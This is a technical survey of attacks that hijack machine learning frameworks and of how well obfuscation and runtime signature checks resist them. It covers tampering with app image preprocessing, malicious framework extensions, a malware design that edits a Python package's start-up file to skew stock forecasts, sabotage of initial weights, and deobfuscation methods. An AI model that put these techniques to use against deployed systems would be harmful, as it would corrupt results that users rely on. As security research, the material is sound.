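# Code obfuscation and runtime signature checks as protections against tampering with machine learning frameworks

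## How a machine learning framework is hijacked, and the two proposed protections

A machine learning framework is software that loads, runs or trains neural networks. Common examples are PyTorch, TensorFlow, TensorFlow Lite (a version for phones and small devices) and ONNX Runtime. A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, with a description of how to combine them. It needs a framework to read the file, perform the arithmetic and return a result, such as a price forecast or the position of a face in a photograph.

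Someone who changes a machine learning framework, or the code around it, can change a model's results without changing the model file. If the software still appears to work normally after such a change, the framework has been hijacked. Two protections are often proposed against this. Obfuscation rewrites code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand, in the hope that an attacker cannot find what to change. Each time the program starts or loads its files, a runtime signature check compares them with a record that the developer has signed cryptographically, and stops the program if a file has changed.

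Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, contrasted the small code size of models with the complexity of the frameworks beneath them, which depend on numerous open-source packages. They disclosed vulnerabilities in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch that an attacker could use to crash an application, take over the system or make a classifier miss what it should recognise. Those flaws were accidental, but a hijacker can hide a deliberate one in the same large body of code.

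### The path of one prediction

Before the model runs, a camera app resizes the photograph, turns it upright and scales its colour values. Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, tampered with this step. They took Android apps that use ML Kit, Google's package of ready-made vision functions, and inserted code into the class that holds an image's height, width and rotation on the way to the model. They managed to modify the code of 261 of 320 apps, but the effects they show come from two, in which a wrong rotation value stopped face detection and selfie segmentation (separating a person from the background). They needed no knowledge of the neural network. Obfuscation that renames classes and variables did not stop them, though they excluded apps with complex encryption.

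On servers and desktop computers, Python code usually loads the model, passes it the prepared input and receives the output. Python files are plain text, so an intruder can edit them without special tools and can alter the input or output by adding a few lines.

Python leaves the heavy arithmetic to compiled libraries, which are files of machine code that multiply matrices and control the graphics processor. Machine code is harder to read and edit than Python, but one altered library affects every model that runs on it. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, call attacks through frameworks and their libraries "lib-based Trojans" and rank them as the most universal of five types. They also judge these attacks easy to carry out and easy to defend against, but did not measure either. Attackers can also target the outside libraries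 that frameworks depend on. TensorFlow relies on NumPy for numerical arrays, and Caffe and Torch rely on OpenCV for image processing. An attacker who replaces OpenCV can change a model's input without altering Caffe itself.

Frameworks also load extensions, which are third-party code, into their own process. No framework can ship with support for every accelerator chip, as Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues explain in *(A)iSpy* (2026), so ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and Nvidia's TensorRT all let outsiders supply operators and hardware backends. An extension runs with the user's permissions, and users can install one from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. During training in ONNX Runtime, an extension can read and write weights and gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts each weight), while a TensorRT plugin receives only the inputs it declares. Rahaman and colleagues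 built a malicious extension, AiSPY, that exploits this access.

Most people think first of attacks on the model file, in which an attacker swaps the weights or hides code that runs when the file is loaded. *Sentry* (2025) presents a system that authenticates models and datasets at run time. It covers tampering in transit, on the user's storage and at the hub that distributes the files, but assumes that the user's verification software is secure. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which deals with malicious model files, likewise assumes "the ML framework itself to be trustworthy". These assumptions keep the research problem manageable, but they exclude an attacker who leaves the model file alone and changes the code that reads it.

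The last possible target is the output, the numbers the framework returns and ordinary code turns into a label, an alarm or a line on a chart. Sang and colleagues suggest, as future work, an attack that changes the probabilities an object detector returns before the app interprets them. They did not test this, but it would take even less understanding of the model than tampering with the input.

### Four attackers

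Which of these stages an attacker can reach depends on the access they start from.

| Attacker | Starting access | What the access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-side attacker | The framework or one of its dependencies, before it reaches the user | Sending altered code to everyone who installs the release |
| User-level intruder | Malware with the same rights as the machine learning program | Editing any file that this user may edit, and interfering with the program as it runs |
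| Administrator-level intruder | Control of the machine's operating system | Changing any file or running program, including the tools that check them |
| Device owner | The app or device in hand | Studying and modifying the software freely, with no deadline |

Rahaman and colleagues cite two dependencies that supplier-side attackers have compromised: XZ Utils, a compression package, and LiteLLM, a toolkit for language models. A user-level intruder is weaker than an administrator-level one, but the difference can be small. A developer who installs PyTorch in a personal folder owns those files, so malware with the developer's rights can rewrite them without gaining further access.

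The term "device owner" covers people who modify apps to distribute them, as well as people tinkering with their own phones. Sang and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads an app, repackages it and offers the result in a third-party app store. Repackaging means unpacking the app, modifying it and signing it again under another key. The victims are the people who install the copy. The attacker can work on the original for as long as necessary, on a machine where no one else can intervene.

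### Malware in a forecasting package

*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, describes how malware could hijack a Python package to attack a stock-price model. It reports measurements of the attacks but only sketches the malware that could deliver them.

The measurements concern N-HiTS, a neural network for forecasting time series. Luszczynski trained it on ten years of daily prices for companies in the S&P 500 index. It reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. The attack changes the input prices slightly so that the forecast tilts up or down. It minimises a loss

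$$c\,e^{-tdm},$$

where $m$ is the slope of the forecast, $t$ is +1 for an upward tilt and −1 for a downward one, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. A slope in the wrong direction makes the loss grow exponentially. At each step the attack computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every input price, moves each price a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts off any change beyond a fixed limit. One version takes $m$ from the two endpoints of the forecast, the other from the line of best fit.

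With the limit at 2% of a share's median price, the endpoint version doubled the average slope, from 0.0337 to 0.0676. When aimed downward, it reduced the slope to almost exactly zero. The average forecast error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26, so someone who monitors only accuracy would notice little. Even a limit of 0.5% raised the slope by about 30%. Luszczynski also trained a small four-layer network to tell altered price series from genuine ones. It was 52% accurate on one attack and 56% on the other, where guessing would give about 50%. This was only one weak filter, and a stronger one might do better. The same kind of network classified 93% of cases correctly when a generative network had produced the fake series.

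All of this assumes that the attacker can alter the inputs and compute gradients through the model, and the malware provides that access. Developers often put a saved model and the code for running it into one Python package, and Python runs the package's start-up file whenever a program imports anything from it. In Luszczynski's design, a tampered start-up file inserts the attack before the call to the model, removes the instructions that switch off gradient calculation, and undoes these edits when the program ends. The attack changes the prices after they have passed any input filter.

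Luszczynski presents this part as pseudocode and reports no run of it. The argument is still plausible, since anyone with write access to the folder can easily edit the Python code. An intruder who can insert code before the model call can also overwrite the forecast directly, without using gradients. The doubled slope therefore measures how well a manipulated input passes for a genuine one, and is little evidence of how hard the package is to hijack.

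Luszczynski names two countermeasures, hashing and code review. The developers can publish a hash of the project folder, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and the installer can verify it to detect tampering by an outsider. This fails against a member of the development team, because the malware is already in the folder when the team computes the hash. Luszczynski considers code review the only clear remedy in that case, and does not mention obfuscation or signatures.

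An installer's check catches changes made before installation, but Luszczynski's threat model includes malware already on the victim's device, which can use user-level access to edit the package after the installer has approved it. Catching that edit requires a check at run time. The check would have to include the start-up file, which stays altered on disk while the file with the model call returns to its original state. It would also have to finish before Python executes the start-up file.

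### Training that fails for no visible reason

The framework also handles training, which starts from weights it draws at random. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2020) studied what a tampered library could do by interfering with that step alone. Their attack only reorders the random numbers, so the mean and variance of the weights stay the same and the usual summary statistics look normal.

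Two successive layers of a network compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + a) + b),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices of weights, $a$ and $b$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The inputs $x$ are typically positive, for example pixel brightness between 0 and 1. The attack collects the smallest weights of $A$, which are mostly negative, in its upper rows. Multiplied by positive inputs, those rows give negative sums, and ReLU turns them into zeros. In $B$, the attack puts the large weights where they multiply these zeros, and the negative weights where they multiply the values that survived. The second layer then outputs almost nothing but zeros, and since a zeroed unit passes no gradient back, the network cannot learn.

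A network that learns nothing would alert its user, so Grosse and colleagues shifted the pattern by a few positions, which leaves a chosen number of units alive. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from above 98% to 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it fell from above 90% to slightly more than 50%, and a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset dropped from 65% to about 50%. The researchers trained 50 networks from different random seeds to estimate each distribution of results. For a matrix of only 100 weights split into equal halves, their formula puts the odds of such an arrangement arising by chance at about one in $10^{29}$. The networks were small, so the experiments do not show whether large modern architectures would suffer as badly.

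To see whether a user would find the cause, Grosse and colleagues searched Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, two question-and-answer sites for programmers, for complaints about failing neural networks. In 115 relevant questions, accuracy was poor on both training and test data, as it would be under the attack. The most common advice was to fix a bug (32.2% of questions), examine or add data (31.3%) or change the model (30.4%). Replies to four questions could have exposed the attack, but three of those questions concerned networks that were not learning at all or whose loss was diverging, which the attacker takes care to avoid. The fourth question drew a recommendation to check the gradients on a small batch of data, which is an indirect hint because the gradients under attack are mathematically correct.

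The searches date from November 2019 and January 2020 and record advice given to people with other problems, so they only approximate what a victim would do. Grosse and colleagues also did not build a way to deliver the altered library, but they argue that a drive-by download, malware that installs itself when someone visits a web page, would be enough. The study still gives modest support to file checks. The symptoms led almost nobody towards the initial weights, whereas comparing the library with its released version would expose the change immediately, however ordinary the weights look.

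### What obfuscation and signatures do

An obfuscation tool may replace descriptive function names with meaningless letters, reorder instructions, or encrypt the text inside a program until it is used. Recovering the meaning, by hand or with tools, is called deobfuscation. The obfuscated program still has to perform the original computation, and its files are as easy to overwrite as before, but an attacker needs more time to work out which bytes to change.

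Comparing hashes works whether or not anyone understands the files' contents, because two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But a hash does not show where a file came from, and an attacker who replaces a download can often replace the hash printed next to it. The developer can address this by using a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. Without the private key, an attacker cannot make a valid signature for a changed file.

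An installer can verify signatures just once, at installation. A runtime signature check repeats the verification when the program starts or as it loads each file. If the program checks its own files, which is called a self-check, someone who can edit the program may also be able to edit the check.

### Secrecy, prevention and detection

Proposals for protecting models often conflate keeping a model secret, preventing tampering, and detecting tampering. A measure can help with one of these goals without helping with the others.

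Much of the research on protecting models concerns keeping them secret. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on phones and other local devices. Half of the defences concerned intellectual property, mainly the theft of models, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes one such defence. It removes the weights from the model file, writes them as constants into the code of a custom inference library, and gives the operators random names that only this library recognises. A thief who opens the model file finds the network's layout but not its weights. According to the paper, developers can also obfuscate the library's code. These measures make the model harder to copy, but they do much less to stop an attacker from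 rotating the input image or overwriting the answer, because neither requires the weights. Moving the weights into the library also means that a signature over the model file alone no longer covers them.

Prevention makes a change impossible or impractical for the attacker. Read-only storage and strict file permissions are preventive, and so is obfuscation to the extent that it makes a useful edit harder. Detection reveals that a change has been made. A signature check detects changes, and if the program then refuses to run, it also prevents the altered code from taking effect. Signing a file does not make it harder to read.

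Not all signature-based protections are meant to address tampering. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) advise framework providers to offer "signature-based model loading" to ensure that the model's users are trusted. This controls access to the model, while checking whether someone has altered the framework is a separate mechanism that addresses a different threat.

Huang and Chen attacked 53 Android apps whose models derived from publicly available ones, and succeeded with 38. They also listed countermeasures for developers, including obfuscating layer names and packing the app (wrapping its code so that analysis tools cannot easily open it). They tested none of these against their own attack, which is typical of how such protections enter the literature. Official guidance is older and more general. MITRE's *Code Signing* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques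 and defences, recommends verifying digital signatures to "prevent untrusted code from executing", but it addresses industrial control systems, not machine learning.

Such advice shows that informed people expect a measure to help, but not how many more hours an attacker would need or how many attacks would fail. Luszczynski's installer hash is also a sensible proposal that nobody in the study tried out. To measure how much a protection hinders an attacker, someone has to attack protected and unprotected copies of the same software and compare the results.

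## How obfuscation changes framework code, and what it cannot hide

Phones often run neural networks on whole numbers, because integer arithmetic is faster and uses less battery. One small step in such a network adds an offset to a sum and replaces a negative result with zero, which is the ReLU operation from Grosse and colleagues' attack. In simplified code:

```
add_bias_relu(x, b):
    s = x + b
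    if s < 0: s = 0
    return s
```

A hijacker can make the layer discard weak signals by changing the first 0 to 1000, and can find the function by its name. Obfuscation tools can obscure such a function in six common ways.

### Renaming, flattening and false branches

Renaming turns the function into `a(c, d)` and the variable `s` into `e`. *IOLLVM* (2022), which extends an open-source obfuscating compiler, reports that renaming left file sizes unchanged and run time at 0.98 of the original, a difference that is presumably noise. No tool can compute the old names from the new code, because the new code doesn't contain them. But a reader can still see that the function adds two numbers and cuts off negative results, and anyone with an unrenamed copy can look up the original names.

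Control-flow flattening cuts a function into pieces and puts them side by side in a loop. A state variable, here `k`, determines which piece runs next:

```
a(c, d):
    k = 3
    loop:
        if k == 3:    e = c + d;  k = 7 if e < 0 else 5
        elif k == 7:  e = 0;      k = 5
        elif k == 5:  return e
```

After flattening, the steps still run in the original order, but the layout no longer shows that order, and a longer function may be split into hundreds of pieces. *IOLLVM* reports 1% more run time and 5% larger files on small test programs. Flattening probably slows a framework's innermost loops more, because the extra jumps keep the processor from handling several numbers at once.

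*TraceLift* (Fu and Gao, 2026) undoes flattening with dynamic slicing. The analyst runs the function in an emulator, records every instruction, and traces the output back through the values that went into it. The state variable selects which piece runs next but doesn't contribute to the value of `e`, so the slice leaves out both the variable and the loop. Each recording covers only one path, so an analyst who ran this function with a positive sum would have to run it again with a negative one to find the line that sets `e` to zero.

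An opaque predicate is a test whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but the analyst has to work out. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) gives the example of a test that makes the program skip bogus code. Here a tool could add the line `if c*(c+1) is odd: e = c - 9*d`. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is even and the assignment never runs. The test adds a multiplication and a comparison each time the program reaches it. Analysts remove such branches with an SMT solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a condition or proves that none exists.

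A subtler version computes a quantity that is always zero and adds it to the result, so tracing back from the output leads to the junk instructions too. Fu and Gao built a 17-instruction example, and their reimplementation of an older slicing method kept all 17. They then checked which quantities varied between runs and removed the six instructions that only ever produced zero.

### Disguised arithmetic

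Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) expressions combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. The sum in the example can become

$$c + d = (c \oplus d) + 2\,(c \wedge d).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ (exclusive or) adds each pair of bits without carrying, and $\wedge$ (and) marks the positions where a carry occurs. For 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, these operations give 110 and 001, or 6 and 1. Each carry moves one place to the left, which doubles the 1, so the sum is 6 + 2 = 8. By applying many such identities, a tool can expand one addition into an expression that fills a page.

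For the simplest class, linear MBA expressions, length is no obstacle to an analyst. Fu and Gao use a method called SiMBA, which relies on the fact that any such expression in two variables equals

$$k_0 + k_1 c + k_2 d + k_3\,(c \wedge d)$$

for some constants. Four evaluations determine them. When both inputs are 0, the disguised sum gives 0, so $k_0 = 0$. When one input is −1 (all bits set) and the other is 0, it gives −1, so $k_1 = k_2 = 1$. When both are −1 it gives −2, which leaves $k_3 = 0$. The expression was $c + d$ all along, and an SMT solver can confirm it.

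Other simplifiers handle harder expressions. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites average accuracies of 99.7%, 84.4% and 76.3% for three such tools, taken from the tools' original papers.

These identities hold for integers, but much of a framework's arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which represent decimals by storing the sign, scale and digits in separate groups of bits. Applying $\oplus$ to those bits gives a number unrelated to the sum, and rounding breaks identities that would otherwise be exact. Hu and colleagues therefore convert each number into a very long integer, with 1,120 bits on each side of the binary point, do the disguised arithmetic on the integers and convert the result back. The results were identical to the originals in every test.

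Disguising a tenth of the floating-point operations in seven models made the models about 40 times slower on average, and disguising all of the operations made them about 62 times slower. ResNet18, an image classifier, went from 15.6 milliseconds to more than 1.5 seconds, at least 97 times slower. The disguises also hindered the three simplifiers, which solved only 64.7%, 57.1% and 36.2% of the expressions even at the mildest setting. Their developers had designed them for integer code, so part of that drop may disappear once someone adapts them to floating-point code.

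### Virtualisation and packing

Virtualisation translates a function into instructions for a computer that does not exist, and adds an interpreter to run them. *Cryptic Bytes* (2024) describes the result as a specialised interpreter with unique bytecode. The example might become the list 17, 17, 42, 63, 8, 99. Only the interpreter defines 17 as "fetch the next input", 42 as "add", 63 as "skip a step unless the total is negative", 8 as "set the total to zero" and 99 as "return". An analyst who opens the program in an ordinary disassembler sees the interpreter's code, but the function looks like data.

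The interpreter executes many real instructions for each invented one. Hu and colleagues quote measurements from the study of NeuroShield, an obfuscator for compiled neural networks. Tigress, a publicly available obfuscator for C programs, made three networks 194 to 258 times slower. Loki, which combines virtualisation with heavy MBA, slowed a digit recogniser by up to 1,700 times. A developer could accept such a slowdown in a licence check that runs once, but hardly in matrix multiplication.

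According to *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026), analysts usually attack virtualised code by recording it as it runs, because the values that the interpreter hides on disk appear during execution. Automation is incomplete. *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) reports recovering small programs with exactly their original behaviour, but leaves the analysis of conditional branches, which occur even in the four-line example, to future work.

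Packing compresses or encrypts the machine code and stores it as data. When the program starts, a short unpacking routine restores the code in memory and jumps to it. Someone who reads the file finds only the routine and what looks like random bytes. Packing slows startup. It also requires an operating system that lets a program execute memory it has just written, which iOS does not allow ordinary apps to do.

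Because a processor cannot execute encrypted instructions, an analyst can wait for the program to decrypt itself and then copy the memory. But some packers erase each piece of code right after it runs. In one of Fu and Gao's tests, a copy of the memory taken at the end held only zeros at the crucial address, so they saved each instruction as the emulator fetched it.

Fu and Gao also combined packing, flattening, opaque predicates and MBA in one function, and their tool reduced 854 recorded instructions to 17. Across 48 builds of twelve ciphers and hash functions, the tool removed an average of 59.8% of the executed instructions. These functions had 42 to 142 instructions each, and none was virtualised. A framework's compiled library contains many thousands of functions, though a hijacker needs to understand only one or two.

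### What the theory rules out

Every technique so far has a known counter-technique, which raises the question of whether a perfect obfuscator could exist. Cryptographers have defined what that would mean. The obfuscated program should be a "virtual black box", from which an attacker can learn only what they could also learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Formally, for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that

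$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(|P|).$$

Here $O(P)$ is the obfuscated version of program $P$. The simulator is given the program's length $|P|$ and can query $P$, but has no access to any code. The term on the right is an error that becomes negligible as $|P|$ grows.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) proves that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs. The core of the proof uses two programs that share two long random secrets, α and β. Program C returns β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the answer is β.

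Someone who can only query C will almost never find α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. But someone who holds the obfuscated code of C can feed it to D, which returns 1 for C and 0 for the always-zero program. The code therefore reveals a fact that querying does not, and no obfuscator can prevent this, because the obfuscated C must still work.

*The impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input or a universal simulator* (2014) calls these functions contrived and notes that black-box obfuscation might still be possible for large classes of other programs. The theorem therefore does not show that every obfuscated framework can be deciphered, or how long deciphering one would take. Even black-box obfuscation would not help a framework much, because a black box still answers queries. Anyone who puts in two small matrices and gets back their product knows what the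 function does.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that cryptographers have achieved. Given two programs of the same size that compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. Any other program of the same size and behaviour would reveal at least as much as the obfuscated one. This guarantee can be valuable for a secret program, but it gives PyTorch almost no protection because the attacker already has the published code, which behaves the same way.

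The known constructions also require a great deal of computation. In one early line of work, the size of the obfuscated program grew with $s^{10.92}$, where $s$ is the size of the original, and later with $s^5$. Even at the later rate, a program of 1,000 operations grows to $10^{15}$, ignoring constant factors. Later constructions are more efficient. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one computationally heavy stage, leaving a decryption step to account for most of the computation. The roadmap of PSE's *Machina iO*, a project at an Ethereum research group, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as an aim for 2026. By comparison, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input for an image classifier, has about 1.2 million bits. The tools that developers use have no such cryptographic guarantee, so only experiments can show how long they resist attack.

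### Matching obfuscated code to the public source

The source code and compiled releases of PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime are public, so an attacker can compare a protected copy with an unobfuscated build of the same version, which they could not do with a company's private program. They can search the protected copy for the function that most resembles the one they want. A correct match gives them the function's original name, source code and comments.

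Security analysts already match public source code to compiled programs to find outdated components. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) deals with finding a function from public C source in a compiled program that is not obfuscated but whose names the developer has removed, and then deciding whether the program contains the vulnerable or the patched version.

*Context-Aware Functional Modeling for Android Third-Party Library Detection* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested library matching under obfuscation. The researchers built 200 open-source Android apps in four ways with Google's standard build tools, and trained a language model for code to recognise 46 public libraries in them. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported libraries that were present with the share of present libraries that were found.

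| How the app was built | Finding the library | Finding the exact version |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 94.2% | 87.4% |
| Unused code removed | 86.0% | 65.9% |
| Unused code removed, rest optimised | 82.4% | 50.2% |
| The same, with names obfuscated | 81.3% | 47.6% |

Obfuscating the names lowered the library score by only 1.1 points. Removing unused code and optimising the rest lowered it more, although developers use these steps to make apps smaller and faster. After both steps, an average of only 16.7% of a library's methods remained to match. The tools that Fan and colleagues compared with their own did much worse on optimised apps. The best of them reached 49.3% in the hardest setting, so attackers with older tools would have more trouble.

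This obfuscation mostly changed names and left control flow alone. Heavier techniques, such as flattening and bogus branches, interfere with matching because they distort control-flow graphs, the maps of possible jumps within a function that many tools compare (*ORCAS*, 2025). *KEENHash* (2025) still reports a mean average precision of 0.77 for its better method, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, when it searched for the ordinary versions of obfuscated compiled programs. These searches matched whole programs, whereas a hijacker has to find a particular function. That is harder, but the hijacker can test each candidate by running it on the same inputs as the public version.

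If an app calls a framework through its standard interface, an attacker may not need to match the obfuscated code to the original. They can build an altered version from the public source and replace the obfuscated library with it. Developers can prevent a simple swap by changing the interface in both the app and the framework, as in the custom inference library with random operator names described earlier, but they then have to repeat that work for every framework update.

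### Names, constants and system calls

An obfuscator is limited in what it can rename because other software must still be able to use the framework. A Python program that calls `torch.matmul` fails if that function has been renamed. A program that uses ONNX Runtime's C interface starts by calling `OrtGetApiBase`. Developers who build the app and the framework together can rename both sides consistently, but a separately installed framework must keep its public names. Fu and Gao used such names to analyse existing Linux programs. Their scanner finds a function's boundaries in the program's symbol table and reads the names of the external functions that the function calls.

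A framework or app also needs the operating system to open files, allocate memory and supply camera images. It must request these services using the operating system's own function names and codes, so the obfuscator cannot change those either.

Sang and colleagues used this to find the image-preparation code they wanted to tamper with. They collected 1,046 image-related apps from Google Play and identified 517 that used TensorFlow Lite, 320 of them with ML Kit. In some apps, renaming had removed the words that would have helped them find the code.

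Obfuscation left the numbers in the code unchanged. Android identifies image formats by fixed codes, and one of them, 842094169, rarely occurs in a program for any other reason (it is the format's name, YV12, with the letters stored as one number). The code also called Android's own functions for reading the height and width of an image, and an app cannot change the names of those functions. Sang and colleagues could recognise the code despite its new name by searching for places where such clues occurred together. The new names were also identical in every app that used the same version of the library, so a location found in one app carried over to others.

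Sang and colleagues modified 261 of 320 apps (81.56%), which is good evidence that renaming does not protect the boundary between an app and its model. They do not report how many of the 320 apps had renamed the code at this boundary, or whether those apps were harder to modify, so the percentage is not a success rate against obfuscation. In their printed examples, the class keeps its original name, `InputImage`, and only its fields have names like `zzd`. Some modified apps would not install, and the study excluded apps with complex encryption, so it did not test strong packing.

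The evidence of harm is weaker. Sang and colleagues show failures in two apps and state that most of a random selection of modified apps malfunctioned, but they give no count. They used Google's sample code, rather than an app from the store, to measure the slowdown from larger images.

Stronger obfuscation would have hidden some of the clues. According to *Cryptic Bytes*, the Tigress obfuscator can replace a constant with code that computes it during execution. An app can also hide a system call through reflection, by looking up the function by name while the program runs. Both measures would defeat a search through the app's files. But Android must still receive the right number and the right call, and a device owner can record them then.

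The inputs and outputs of a framework function are exposed in the same way. After all six transformations, the example function still receives two numbers and returns one. Obfuscation can make the call harder to find, but an attacker who finds it can change either number before the call, or the result afterwards, without deciphering the function's code.

### How many apps obfuscate their code

Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025) report the most recent large count in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*. They trained classifiers on apps they had obfuscated themselves, applied them to 548,967 free apps, and classified 56.25% as obfuscated. The share rose to about 66% among apps last updated in 2023, and was 92.5% among the thousand top-ranked apps in the newer of their two collections. On unfamiliar test apps, the detector produced no false positives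 but missed 12% to 15% of the obfuscated ones, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

The study reports renaming in 99.62% of the obfuscated apps, altered control flow in 81.04%, and encrypted text in 62.76%. The last two figures are hard to reconcile because the study also attributes 40.92% of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, which neither alters control flow nor encrypts text. At most 59.08% could have used either technique, unless developers combined several tools or included libraries that other companies had already obfuscated.

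These numbers do not measure how many machine learning frameworks are obfuscated. ProGuard and its successor R8 rewrite an app's Java and Kotlin code but not its compiled native libraries, where TensorFlow Lite does its arithmetic. An app can therefore count as obfuscated even if its framework library is byte-for-byte identical to the public release.

### What obfuscation costs the defender

When an obfuscated program crashes, its error report lists functions with names like `a` and `b`. To read the report, the developer needs the table of old and new names for that exact release, which R8 produces with each build. A customer of an obfuscated framework does not have the table and cannot search public forums for the error. Flattening and virtualisation make failures even harder to diagnose. For example, a debugger that stops inside a virtualised function shows the interpreter's code instead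 of the step that failed.

Obfuscation also makes security audits harder. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) names aggressive shrinking, obfuscation and optimisation as causes of failure in existing detection tools. An auditor usually needs to know the exact version of a library, because a vulnerability may be present in one release and fixed in the next. The score for identifying exact versions fell to 47.6% in Fan and colleagues' tests. When they scanned 1,081 apps from Google Play, their tool reported 3,478 cases of a library version with a known vulnerability. At that level of accuracy, someone has to check each report by hand. Trying several versions is practical for an attacker who has chosen a single app, but not for an auditor responsible for a thousand.

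Niroshan and colleagues add that obfuscation hampers malware analysts and app-store reviewers. It can also help someone attacking a framework. If an attacker at the supplier alters the source before the developer runs the obfuscator, the obfuscator hides the malicious code along with the rest, and a customer can no longer find it by comparing the library with the public release.

Reproducible builds help detect tampering during the build. Independent parties compile the same source code and check that they all get the same file. Obfuscation can interfere with this check because obfuscators often make random choices. Hu and colleagues' tool assembles its disguised expressions from randomly drawn terms, so two builds of the same source will normally differ. The developer could publish the random seed and settings so that others can repeat the build. But if the framework is open source, an attacker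 could then repeat it too, and learn which obfuscated code came from which line of the original.

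## Tests of obfuscation on neural-network code

Researchers usually test obfuscation on neural-network code to see whether a thief can still copy the model. The attackers in these tests read and run the code but do not alter it for a victim to run. The results therefore apply to hijacking only where an attacker must understand the code before changing it.

The most detailed tests concern compiled networks. Compilers such as TVM and Glow turn a trained model into a stand-alone program for one kind of processor. The program includes the code for the network's operators (steps such as convolution or matrix multiplication), which a framework library normally supplies. An attacker who can identify the operators can reconstruct the model's design and knows which function to change.

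### Recovering a layer from one output value

*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes four properties that make compiled networks easy to analyse. First, the compiler normally gives each operator its own function, and general obfuscators transform each function separately, so the boundaries between operators remain visible. Second, the code almost never branches on its input. Even ReLU becomes a single instruction that takes the larger of two numbers, so one run on random data executes nearly all of an operator's code. Third, the arithmetic is floating-point, which most tools for disguising arithmetic cannot handle, although Hu and colleagues later produced a floating-point version. Fourth, an operator is a set of nested loops that computes every output value in the same way.

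Their example is a convolution that slides a 2×2 filter over a 3×3 input:

```
input         filter      output
I0 I1 I2      W0 W1       O0 O1
I3 I4 I5      W2 W3       O2 O3
I6 I7 I8
```

The analyst calls the function with random numbers and logs every memory access. The function reads one block of nine numbers and another of four, and writes a block of four, so the analyst knows the sizes of the input, filter and output. In a second run, the analyst records every instruction until the last write to $O_0$, then traces back from that value and discards the instructions that did not contribute to it. Symbolic execution, which runs code with letters in place of numbers, turns what is left into a formula:

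$$O_0 = I_0W_0 + I_1W_1 + I_3W_2 + I_4W_3.$$

The input positions are 0, 1, 3 and 4. The jump from 1 to 3 shows that each input row holds three numbers and that the filter is 2×2. A filter of this size fits into a 3×3 input in four places, which matches the four outputs. The analyst can now write the other three formulas without recording anything more. For example, the last output is $I_4W_0 + I_5W_1 + I_7W_2 + I_8W_3$.

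None of this requires reading the code in its original order. The backward trace leaves out most of the instructions that flattening and virtualisation add, as it did for flattening in Fu and Gao's work.

### Four general obfuscators

Zhong and colleagues built this attack by extending BTD, a 2023 decompiler for neural-network programs. They tested it on three image classifiers and three language models, one of which processes protein sequences. Fusor protected the programs with opaque predicates, while OLLVM used flattening, opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic. Tigress and Loki virtualised the programs. For comparison, the researchers also ran DnD, which decompiles programs without executing them, on the image classifiers. The table gives the number of operator functions each attack recovered, with NeuroShield, the researchers' own obfuscator, in the last row.

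| Protection | DnD, vision | Extended BTD, vision | Extended BTD, language | BTD's time, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 38 minutes |
| Fusor | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 47 minutes |
| OLLVM | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 | 10.7 hours |
| Tigress | 0 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 440 of 464 | 6.7 days |
| NeuroShield | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 | 1.7 hours |

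Across the four general obfuscators, the extended BTD recovered 98.5% of the functions. It missed 24, all in language models protected by Tigress, because the recordings exceeded a one-terabyte limit. A larger disk might have allowed it to recover those too. With Loki, only the two smallest models could finish a prediction, and the attack recovered all ten of their functions.

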